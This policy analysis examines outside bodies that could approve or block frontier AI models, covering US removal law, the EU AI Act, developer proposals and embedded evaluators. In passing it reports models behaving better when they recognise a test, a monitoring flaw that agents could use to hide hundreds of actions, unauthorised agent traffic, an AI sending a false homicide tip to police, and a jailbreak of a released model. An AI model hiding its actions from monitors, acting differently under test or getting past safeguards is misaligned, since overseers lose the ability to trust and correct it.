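Yoshino and his fellow member Ronaldo Lemos want AI companies to create independent bodies that make specific decisions and publish their reasons. These bodies should have irrevocable funding and members from around the world, who serve fixed, staggered terms and can be removed only for cause. They should judge the company against standards that it cannot change for its own convenience. They should clearly separate binding decisions from advice, and the company should have to respond publicly to both.

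Suzanne Nossel, another member of the board, has criticised the document Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, which sets out how its models should behave. Yoshino and Lemos report her argument that the document has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise the rights of Claude's users. This concern is different from a worry about unsafe releases, so a body that addressed it might hear appeals from users, as Meta's board does, but have no role in deciding whether to release the next model.

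All three serve on the board they offer as a model, so they have an interest in its reputation, but they also point out its faults. Yoshino says that if the board were starting today, it should not depend on Meta alone for money. When he joined, he worried about becoming a "heat shield" that protected Meta from criticism and regulation. He says he has seen no evidence that the board has slowed regulation, though such an effect would be hard to detect.

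Meta hoped other platforms would join the board, but none did. According to Yoshino, rivals feared for their confidential information, did not want to give Meta more credit, and could read the board's published opinions for free. Klonick adds that companies such as TikTok considered creating their own boards but saw no need, because their reputations were not suffering as Meta's had. Yoshino expects AI companies will likewise wait for a crisis.

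If an approver meant to serve several developers begins as one company's project, it may never win over the others, so it would be better for several developers to fund it from the start. Free riding should be less of a problem for an approver than for an adviser, because a developer can use published advice without paying for it but would still need the approver's consent to release its own model.

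Yoshino and Lemos list detailed protections for funding and tenure but say much less about access to the company's internal information, which was a weak point at both DeepMind and OpenAI. They also do not specify whether the body should decide before or after a company acts. The writer in Just Security comes closer to proposing an approval right, arguing that a body that responds only to individual cases after harm has occurred is too slow for AI. The writer also proposes an industry-wide fund so that no single company would control the money.

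### The cases side by side

| Body | Its power | Who chose it | Who could end it | Its objection | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's panel | Inspect and publish | DeepMind | DeepMind or its owner | Alphabet might override promises | Google took over the division, and the panel closed |
| Google's AI council | Advise | Google | Google | None, as it never met | Google dissolved it after protests |
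| Axon's ethics board | Advise | Axon | Axon | Drones armed with Tasers | Axon announced them, then paused. Nine members resigned |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's safety board | Review models before release | The two companies | The two companies | No known refusal | Microsoft ran a test without its approval |
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | Dismiss the chief executive | Existing directors | Legally, only the directors | Altman's lack of candour | Altman returned within five days, and three directors left |
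| Meta's Oversight Board | Overrule Meta on single posts, advise on policy | Meta at first, now the board | Meta, by letting the money run out | Individual posts and general policies | Meta obeys on posts but sets policy itself |

Six cases are too few to show which safeguard matters most, especially because bodies with weak powers also tend to have members whose appointment the company controls. In none of the six did an outside body with a binding right of approval refuse a frontier model, so the failures of advisory panels cannot show that a stronger body would also fail.

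The public record also overrepresents conflict, so successful refusals are probably more common than the known cases suggest. Mass resignations and a chief executive's dismissal make headlines, but a company that drops a product after a warning has little reason to announce it, and its advisers may have promised confidentiality. The public learned of the two delays that OpenAI's safety committee had requested only because Kolter testified in a lawsuit.

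Quiet failures are missing too, because a panel that withdraws an objection after a private conversation leaves no more trace than one that gets its way. Companies unwilling to accept any outside check never created a body that could object. Of the six, Meta's board has the fullest public record, because it publishes its decisions and tracks what Meta does about its advice. Its binding rulings are also usually the least burdensome for the company.

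## What the law says about removing regulators and blocking AI models

Google could close its AI council because Google had created it. No AI company could close a regulator set up by Congress, but the president can dismiss the regulator's head. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court held that Congress generally cannot prevent such dismissals, so the president is the obvious person for a developer to persuade if it wants a regulator's refusal reversed.

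The Constitution requires the Senate's consent when presidents appoint senior officials, but apart from impeachment, it has no rule on removing them. The Supreme Court has been developing the rules on removal for a century.

### A postmaster and a trade commissioner

In 1920 President Woodrow Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without seeking the Senate's consent, which an 1876 law required. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down that requirement by six votes to three. Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that a president can carry out the laws only through subordinates, and so must be free to remove those he no longer trusts.

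The Court limited this rule nine years later. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition, because they disagreed about policy. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Humphrey died, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the justices unanimously sided with the estate. They accepted that a president could dismiss purely executive officers for any reason, but considered the FTC's duties mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", as Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) recounts. The Court also reasoned, much as Hamilton had about judges, that nobody can count on officials to defy someone who can dismiss them at will.

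For decades, Congress relied on *Humphrey's Executor* when it created commissions whose members served fixed terms and could be removed only for cause. A commission that approved AI models would have fit this pattern.

### How the protection narrowed

After a series of accounting scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Several AI proposals involve a similar public body to supervise private auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appointed the board's members and could remove them only for good cause. Everyone in the case assumed that the president could also remove the SEC's members only for cause.

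In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the board members' two layers of protection from removal were unconstitutional. A president who thought a board member was doing badly could dismiss neither that member nor the Securities and Exchange commissioners who refused to do so.

The justices removed the board members' protection from removal but left the board and its powers in place. Courts would probably treat an AI approver the same way, so it would keep the power to block models but lose its independence from the president. If Congress wanted only a protected approver to hold that power, it would have to write into the statute that the power ends if the protection ends.

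*Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) concerned an agency with a single director, whom the president could dismiss only for cause. Five justices held that one person with that protection could not hold so much power. They kept the protection that *Humphrey's Executor* allows for members of commissions, but only commissions that "do not wield substantial executive power". *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) applied the same reasoning to the director of a housing finance agency.

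Seila Law, a law firm that the bureau was investigating, challenged the director's job protection to avoid handing over documents. The firm won and the director lost her protection, but the victory gained the firm little in practice because she approved the demand again and won in the lower court. A developer denied permission to release a model could challenge its approver in the same way.

### Trump v. Slaughter

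In March 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC whose term ran until 2029. He alleged no misconduct, and the only reason she was given was that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. A trial court ruled for her under *Humphrey's Executor*, and the Supreme Court took the case before an appeals court had reviewed it, according to DLA Piper (2026).

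On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts based his reasoning on Article II of the Constitution, which gives the executive power to the president. He regarded the FTC's enforcement of some 80 statutes, covering almost every part of the economy, as simply executing the law. Roberts reasoned that people who use the president's power must answer to him so that he can answer to the voters. Congress cannot make a president keep officials he wants to remove, though the Senate can refuse to confirm his nominees.

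Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, complained that the majority had undone "centuries of political practice", according to Straight Arrow News' *Court expands presidential power over independent agencies*. She expected dozens of independent commissions to become ordinary executive agencies.

Under the current rule, the president must be able to dismiss at will any principal officer who exercises executive power, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court reshapes independent agency removals carves out Fed* (2026). Principal officers are, roughly, those with no superior except the president. Financial Express' *SCOTUS expands Trump powers over independent govt agencies* notes that more than two dozen other agencies have similar protections against removal, and that the Court did not clearly decide whether those protections stand.

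There is little doubt that the president could remove at will the leaders of an agency with the power to forbid a company to release an AI model, because the agency would be enforcing a statute against private firms, as the FTC does. Giving the agency five members from both parties would not protect them from removal, because the FTC was designed that way too.

### The exception for the Federal Reserve

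The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently on the same day. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over an allegation of mortgage fraud that she denied. In *Trump v. Cook* the justices voted 5–4 to let her stay in office while her lawsuit continues. The ruling was narrow and, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, faulted the administration for not letting Cook argue her case. Governors therefore keep their for-cause protection for now, but the Court has not settled how serious a cause must be.

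Congress may not be able to give an AI approver the same exception as the Federal Reserve. The justices have defended that exception partly on historical grounds. In a 2025 order quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*, they called the Federal Reserve a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in the tradition of the first national banks. An AI agency has no such history. Roberts also wrote in *Slaughter* that some offices carry no executive power, and gave the courts and the Federal Reserve as examples, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). An AI approver would decide whether a company may sell a product, which looks much more like the FTC's work than like setting interest rates.

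A body that only tests models and publishes the results would be easier to protect from dismissal by the president. The Government Accountability Office investigates federal spending for Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that this official may not exercise executive power because Congress can remove him. An AI evaluator in that office could publish an embarrassing report without fearing the president, but it could not stop a release. US law therefore tends to give approvers less protection when they have more power to block models.

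### What a dismissal achieves

Suppose a president wants a model released and the head of the AI agency does not. If the agency holds a halting right, the president can dismiss the head and leave the post vacant, and the release goes ahead. This would be hard to challenge in court, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should normally not review an agency's decision to take no enforcement action.

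If a model needs the agency's approval before release, it stays off the market while the regulator's post is vacant. To get it released, the president has to fill the post with someone who will approve it, and that person has to find that the model meets the standard in the statute. A court can review the finding and the reasons for it. This is a good argument for requiring approval before release when the law cannot protect the regulator from removal.

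Court review would still favour developers, because anyone who sues has to show a concrete injury. A company whose billion-dollar release is blocked can easily show one. Someone who thinks the agency wrongly approved a model may find that a small risk of a catastrophe that would harm everyone doesn't count.

Congress can still protect the agency's funding. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld an arrangement under which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve instead of asking Congress every year. A similar arrangement would prevent a hostile Congress from cutting off an AI agency's funds, but a president who can dismiss the agency's head would have a large say in how it spends them.

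### Private bodies with public powers

The president cannot dismiss the governors of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), because it is a private organisation. American stockbrokers must join FINRA to deal with the public, and it writes rules for them, charges them fees and can fine or expel them. Congress could in principle set up a similar body for AI developers.

The Supreme Court has long been suspicious of giving businesses legal power over their competitors. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) it struck down a law under which the larger coal producers could set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, it accepted private boards that proposed coal prices, because a public commission could approve, reject or change the proposals. FINRA operates on the same legal basis, because the SEC reviews its rules and penalties.

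The timing of the review also matters. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the case. Expulsion could have ruined the firm before any public official examined the decision, and two of the three judges thought this probably gave a private body too much power. The ruling was preliminary and covered only expulsion. Refusing one AI release would hurt a developer but rarely destroy it, so courts might allow the refusal to take effect before a public agency reviewed it. The agency would still need the power to overrule the refusal, and the president could probably dismiss the people who run the agency.

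Private status would then partly protect an approver. The president could not remove the experts who refused a release, so a government official would have to overrule them, presumably in writing, and take responsibility for it. Adding government appointees to the body would weaken this protection. The accounting board in *Free Enterprise Fund* was formally a private non-profit, but because the SEC appointed its members, both sides accepted that it counted as part of the government.

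Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for AI. These limits would apply to such a body if Congress let it block releases, but not if it only published voluntary tests.

### Who can block a model now

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the clearest statutory power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access through an interface or the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

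This is a halting right, because a developer does not need the Commission's consent before it puts a model on the market. The Commission does get some warning, since developers must notify it within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross a threshold of computing power, and they can know this before training ends. But the Act's preamble largely excludes models that a company uses only internally, so the Commission could learn of a dangerous model and have little power over it until the developer releases it.

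The European Parliament can remove the whole European Commission by a two-thirds vote, and the Commission's president can require a single member to resign. No US company or US president can dismiss a commissioner, though a foreign government could still apply pressure, for instance by threatening tariffs.

The American state laws do not require outside consent to train or release a model. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, but it cannot order a developer to hold back a model. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that developers can satisfy such a law through paperwork. His example is Anthropic, which wrote a framework for SB 53 while keeping its own separate safety policy.

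New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have given the state grounds to go to court, though it would not have given anyone a right to approve releases. The amended law dropped it. OpenAI says Illinois's SB 315 shares common requirements with the California and New York laws, and its proposal for federal legislation treats a formal role for government testers as a step beyond all three.

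### Does the White House already have a veto?

Federal law does not require anyone's consent to release an AI model. Third Way, a centrist think tank in Washington, nevertheless claims in its memo *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) that the government already has "a standing veto over which models reach the market". The claim rests mainly on one instance.

On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive against Fable 5, an Anthropic model already available. Export controls restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, but this directive in effect suspended access worldwide. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, and told officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. The *Wall Street Journal*, which Sexton cites, traced the order to talks between Amazon's chief executive and US officials. The government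 later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or what had changed.

Sexton also points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities and got no such order. Anthropic had by then fallen out with the Department of War, and he asks whether the administration was inclined to punish the company. Nothing in the memo proves that it was. But the suspicion is damaging even if it is unfounded, and an approver that gives no reasons cannot easily disprove it.

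"Standing veto" overstates what happened. The government used something like a halting right when it stopped a model after release, and one case does not show that it could or would do this to every developer. The legal tool it used, export controls, might not reach a training run inside the United States whose product never leaves the company. The episode is much better evidence for the weaker claim that officials who want to stop a public model can find a way to do it quickly without a law written for the purpose.

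The weaker claim is enough to answer a common objection to giving the government a power to block models, which is that the power could be misused for political ends. If the government can already block a model through export controls, refusing to pass a law leaves that power in place without published criteria. Sexton wants decisions to be transparent, limited in time and as reversible as possible, and to apply equally to all developers. A president could still dismiss an official who followed these rules, but would find it harder to pretend that the rules required the resulting decision.

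### A test that cannot stop a release

OpenAI published a plan for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, in June 2026. Its main element is a compulsory pre-release evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that now tests models by voluntary agreement. According to Khan (2026), who reviewed the plan clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology in a paper with the same title, CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a model. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

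The following table compares this with the two rights that could stop a release.

| What the evaluator does | OpenAI's June plan | Halting right | Approval right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the model safe enough | Release | Release | Release |
| Finds it too dangerous | Release allowed, with the findings published | No release | No release |
| Misses the deadline | Release allowed | Release | No release yet |

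All three outcomes in the first column are lawful releases. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response, and could still face lawsuits for severe harm. Khan thinks this is workable for most risks but weakest for catastrophes, because neither publicity nor a lawsuit can undo one. The requirement would also be weakest when CAISI was busiest, because a missed deadline would give the developer automatic permission. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead.

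Khan concedes that OpenAI's design has a legitimate aim, which is to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and the public. But under that design, nobody outside the company can stop a release.

CAISI's lack of resources is a serious problem under any of the three rules. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million and wants at least $100 million a year. The office would need secure facilities for classified work and experts who could earn far more at the companies they evaluate. It would also need agreed ways to measure dangers such as loss of control, and none exist yet. Khan thinks computing power is not the main difficulty, because testing a model takes little of it compared with training one.

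Perhaps the government should not be able to block models if it cannot evaluate them competently. Sexton says new models appear every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration can take years over a decision. Khan points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting critical cyber incidents, officials had not settled which incidents it covered. But there are only about five frontier developers, so an AI agency would have far fewer applications than a drug regulator. Khan still thinks government testers could be faster to set up than a new industry of licensed private assessors, and harder for developers to influence.

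### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It relies on private auditors, called independent verification organisations, which the government would license and developers would pay. An auditor that sees an imminent catastrophic risk in a model would have 72 hours to alert the secretary of commerce. According to Sexton, the secretary could then issue an emergency order to halt the model or limit its use, even during development.

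The bill would cover training, unlike most existing law. But Sexton objects that it never requires anyone to decide beforehand whether a model should be released. The developer can continue if the auditor sees no imminent danger, or if the auditor sees one but the secretary does not act.

Private auditors might be less exposed to political pressure than officials, but under this bill they cannot block a model themselves. The secretary can, but the president can dismiss the secretary at will. Developers also have influence over whether auditors report problems, because they pay the auditors' fees, as the plants did for pollution auditors in Gujarat. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund would help reduce that influence.

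### Amodei's speed limit

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed five principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and "pacing the frontier". He had already argued in June for a testing regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed the tests.

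Two of the principles include a power to block AI models. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes one in which government agencies, or third parties they license, would test models and could stop those with an unacceptable risk. Under the other, regulators could block the training or use of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Companies would have to assess the risks of internal training and use as well as of releases, so the regulator would have an assessment to examine before a model was finished.

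The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the delay to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would give people time to study each model before it speeds up the next round of research.

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March. Under a 90-day rule, it could not use the model for research on new models until 30 May. If the agency did nothing, the wait would end on that date. If the developer finished a new model every six months, it could use each one to help develop the next for only about half of that time, although it could use older models throughout.

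Nobody has to approve anything for the first 90 days, so a president cannot shorten the wait by dismissing an official. An understaffed agency is also a smaller problem. But the law would need to define precisely when training ends. Otherwise, a developer might use an unfinished version of the model for research, or keep training it slightly so that the 90 days never began. Someone inside the company would have to check for this, and an embedded evaluator could do it.

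Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, with an exception for safety research. It has also postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour fits human intentions). These steps burden the company, but they are voluntary and Anthropic can end them. Amodei himself says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

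Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that the plan would let large companies capture the regulator. He thought only companies with large legal teams could comply, so the present leaders would write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also complained that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off.

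A law can limit the second danger by covering only the most capable models, so that small companies are exempt until they reach the frontier. A newcomer then faces the cost just as it becomes a serious competitor, and Khan says much depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for the tests. Public funding could cover a newcomer's first evaluation.

Incumbents can also gain influence through technical standards. If the leading developers supply the measurements that define a dangerous model, they shape the law even if an agency signs it. Khan accepts that the agency needs their expertise, but recommends that the methods be published and independently checked, and that the agency write the final standards itself. Because these measures would not stop an official from going easy on a future employer, she also wants rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period before officials can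 join the industry.

### Altman's limits without a regulator

A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how much smarter than people AI may become, though the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes these as principles for shared industry standards.

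If a developer has to show an outside body that its safeguards are sufficient, the standard in effect gives that body the right to approve further progress. The standard would add little to OpenAI's existing procedures if the developer only had to satisfy itself. An agreement among rivals to limit their products could also raise problems under competition law, unless a statute permitted it.

OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is roughly as uncertain at each step as someone choosing among 10 equally likely words, and better models have lower scores. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls perplexity the closest approximation to a model's IQ.

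A numerical threshold would leave less room for argument than a general judgment of danger, and an outsider could check it. But perplexity scores are comparable only if every developer uses the same test text and counts words the same way. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI would use other evaluations alongside perplexity, and proposes that the first threshold depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the model.

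### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Power | What triggers it | If nobody acts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's June plan | Test and recommend | Release of a highly capable model | Release goes ahead | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act | Suspend or restrict | An auditor reports imminent catastrophic risk | Model goes ahead | Commerce secretary, whom the president appoints and can dismiss |
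| Amodei: blocking | Block training, use or release | Unacceptable risk, or capability ahead of safety | Apparently, model goes ahead | Agencies or third parties they license |
| Amodei: waiting period | Delay use in building successors | A new frontier model | Wait ends after 60 to 90 days | The statute, though an agency can extend it |
| Altman and Brockman | Stop at a capability threshold | Safeguards not shown to be sufficient | Progress stops, if developers comply | Not settled |

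Only the last proposal clearly requires a developer to show something before proceeding, and it has no regulator to enforce it. The blocking power Amodei proposes could become an approval right if Congress required a passing result before each release or training run. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes his testing principle as allowing the regulator to ban a model that proved too dangerous, which is closer to a halting right.

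### Would China overtake?

Trump has argued that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up. This objection applies to any approver that causes real delay, however independent it is. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. A 90-day delay would use up a quarter to half of that lead, and a similar delay for every generation of models would soon use up the rest if Chinese developers kept their pace.

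InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei's reply is to slow China as well. He would block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment, cut off remote access to data centres and do more to stop Chinese companies from copying American models. The calculation above also overstates the harm from his waiting period, because it would delay only one use of a new model and researchers could still work with older ones.

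That reply depends on export controls that may leak. An approver could also ask for delays much longer than 90 days, and nobody knows how Chinese developers would respond if American ones slowed down. The objection is a fair reason to limit how long a refusal lasts without review, but a weaker reason to have no approver, because an American model that escapes control or helps someone build a weapon is dangerous whichever country is ahead.

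Other critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Nobody would have to approve the banned models, but somebody would still have to decide which models are too powerful to control.

### Whether states may go further

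OpenAI's June plan would have Congress override state laws on the same safety risks. Khan warns that this could end working state laws years before the federal system is ready. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to set stricter rules in most areas.

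The choice also affects how independent an American approver could be. *Trump v. Slaughter* interprets the president's powers under the federal Constitution and does not govern how a state organises its own agencies. California or New York could therefore create an AI commission whose members the president could not dismiss over a decision. If the state's constitution allows it, the members could be protected from the governor too. Developers would surely challenge a state that tried to block a model for the whole country, and a state could control only sales and activity within its reach, but several of the largest developers have their headquarters in California. If Congress overrides state law on frontier safety, it will block the only American legislatures that can still protect an approver from dismissal.

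## Designs for an outside approver of AI decisions

The president can dismiss the head of a federal agency, but not the members of a private panel that a developer has created by contract, because they hold no government power. The danger is that the developer can remove them instead. How easily it could do so depends on details such as who picks the members and how the contract ends. A few researchers have written designs that cover these details.

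### A board that the company agrees to obey

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes the choices a company faces when it sets up an ethics board, which it defines as any group meant to promote ethical behaviour in the company. Such a board could review model releases and might have the power to veto or delay them.

A board can be inside or outside the company. The members of an internal board are employees, so they know how the company works and whom to ask for information. But management can disband the board, and no court will enforce its decisions. An external board is a separate legal body, such as a non-profit, and the company can promise in a contract to follow its decisions. It could also build expertise by serving several companies. Schuett and his co-authors expected few companies to agree to an external board, because it would take power away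 from them.

They suggest that a special committee choose the first members and that the board choose all later members itself, so that the company can't gradually change the board's direction. Removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct. Disagreement over a decision should never be grounds for removal.

Reviewing frontier models would take far more time than most existing boards have given. Axon's first ethics board, for example, had only two official meetings a year. Full-time members would understand the company better, but they would cost more, and few people with the right expertise would leave their existing work. Direct funding from the company also gives it leverage over the board, so the researchers prefer funding the board through a trust several years in advance, as Meta does for its Oversight Board.

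Voting rules can matter as much as membership. If the quorum or the required majority is too high, a board may be unable to decide anything, a problem Schuett and colleagues call a bias towards inaction. This is a danger mainly when the board has a right to halt. They also warn that a board that can meet only when the company asks cannot respond to an emergency.

Even a binding decision would not physically stop a release. The worst legal consequence the researchers foresee for the company is liability for breach of contract. If the contract set damages at $300 million and the release were worth $1 billion, the developer could ignore the board, pay the damages and still gain $700 million. A court can sometimes order a company to keep its promise when money would be a poor remedy, but the board would have to obtain that order before the release.

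The contract may also let the company overrule the ethics board. One option is to let the company's directors override a decision by at least as large a majority as the ethics board reached. A 4–1 refusal would then be overturned if six of seven directors voted to go ahead. Six votes may not be hard to get if most of the directors joined under the current chief executive.

A board this powerful would itself need supervision. Schuett and his co-authors suggest a central body to oversee the ethics boards of several companies, but leave the idea for future research. They also warn that a company's staff might assess models less carefully if they expected the board to catch their mistakes.

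### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outside testers wanted this. METR had objected that a test just before release comes too late. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual. And much of the risk depends on things that no test of the model reveals, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to warnings.

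On 29 September President Trump and executives from six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the National Law Review, each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks whether they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the auditors' reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

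The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It leaves open who chooses and pays the auditor, what counts as independent, and whether anyone publishes the results. It also does not specify what the board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious danger. A committee would satisfy the accord even if it could not halt a release and could only read reports and press management to act on them.

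In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted content. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

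METR is so far the only evaluator with this level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's permission to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in a developer or depend on it financially or operationally.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, the consultancy it named as its first embedded evaluator, is hard to reconcile with that standard. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. Anthropic would then have no fee to use as leverage over them, though relying on their own money may limit how many staff they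 can send.

OpenAI began with a pilot between 21 July and 11 August. The safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who worked under escort, to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

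OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors give them less access than METR has at Anthropic. Apollo's team of six has four months, and Transluce has six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that such work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

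Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed also argued that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. They may resent their former employer, but they had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and knew how such arrangements operate.

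None of these outsiders can stop a training run or a release, but they may still influence one. A developer might hesitate to go ahead while METR is preparing a damning report. The pilot at OpenAI shows that evaluators without a veto can get a company to repair its safeguards, at least when the repairs do not threaten a launch.

The government has asked for a little more than the accord requires, but the added duty begins only once something has gone wrong. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to police in Philadelphia, Trump's Super Intelligence Force announced that companies must report security incidents and remedy the harm. It called this "not optional", according to *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

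### A supervisor with the power to stop

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes embedding a supervisory team in each frontier developer. The team would have an employee's access, independent funding and, unlike the current evaluators, the authority to halt certain actions. Three of the four researchers disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they might benefit if companies adopted ideas like theirs.

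All participating developers would pay into a common fund, like the central pool in the Gujarat audit experiment, and an independent body would manage the fund. One person could stop a training run or a release. That person would not report to the developer's chief executive, and the developer could not dismiss them.

A concern would go first to a named senior person at the developer, then to the developer's board and finally to the independent body, with a time limit for each step. At the top of this ladder is the power to stop any of three actions:

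- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous AI agents operate outside a sandbox.

These are rights to halt, and the list does not cover most internal use of a finished model or changes to a run already under way. Rosenbacke and his co-authors also warn that a developer could formally accept the supervisor's power but negotiate a list of triggers that no real decision ever meets.

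Each developer would publish a map of who holds these powers, who can override them, and which body must be told about an override. It could do this now without a contract, and the researchers ask only for publication at this stage.

They would also have developers publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Comparing the two would show whether reviewers were falling behind. OpenAI engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An outside supervisor with the same access might well have taken as long to understand it.

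### Bank supervision and Credit Suisse

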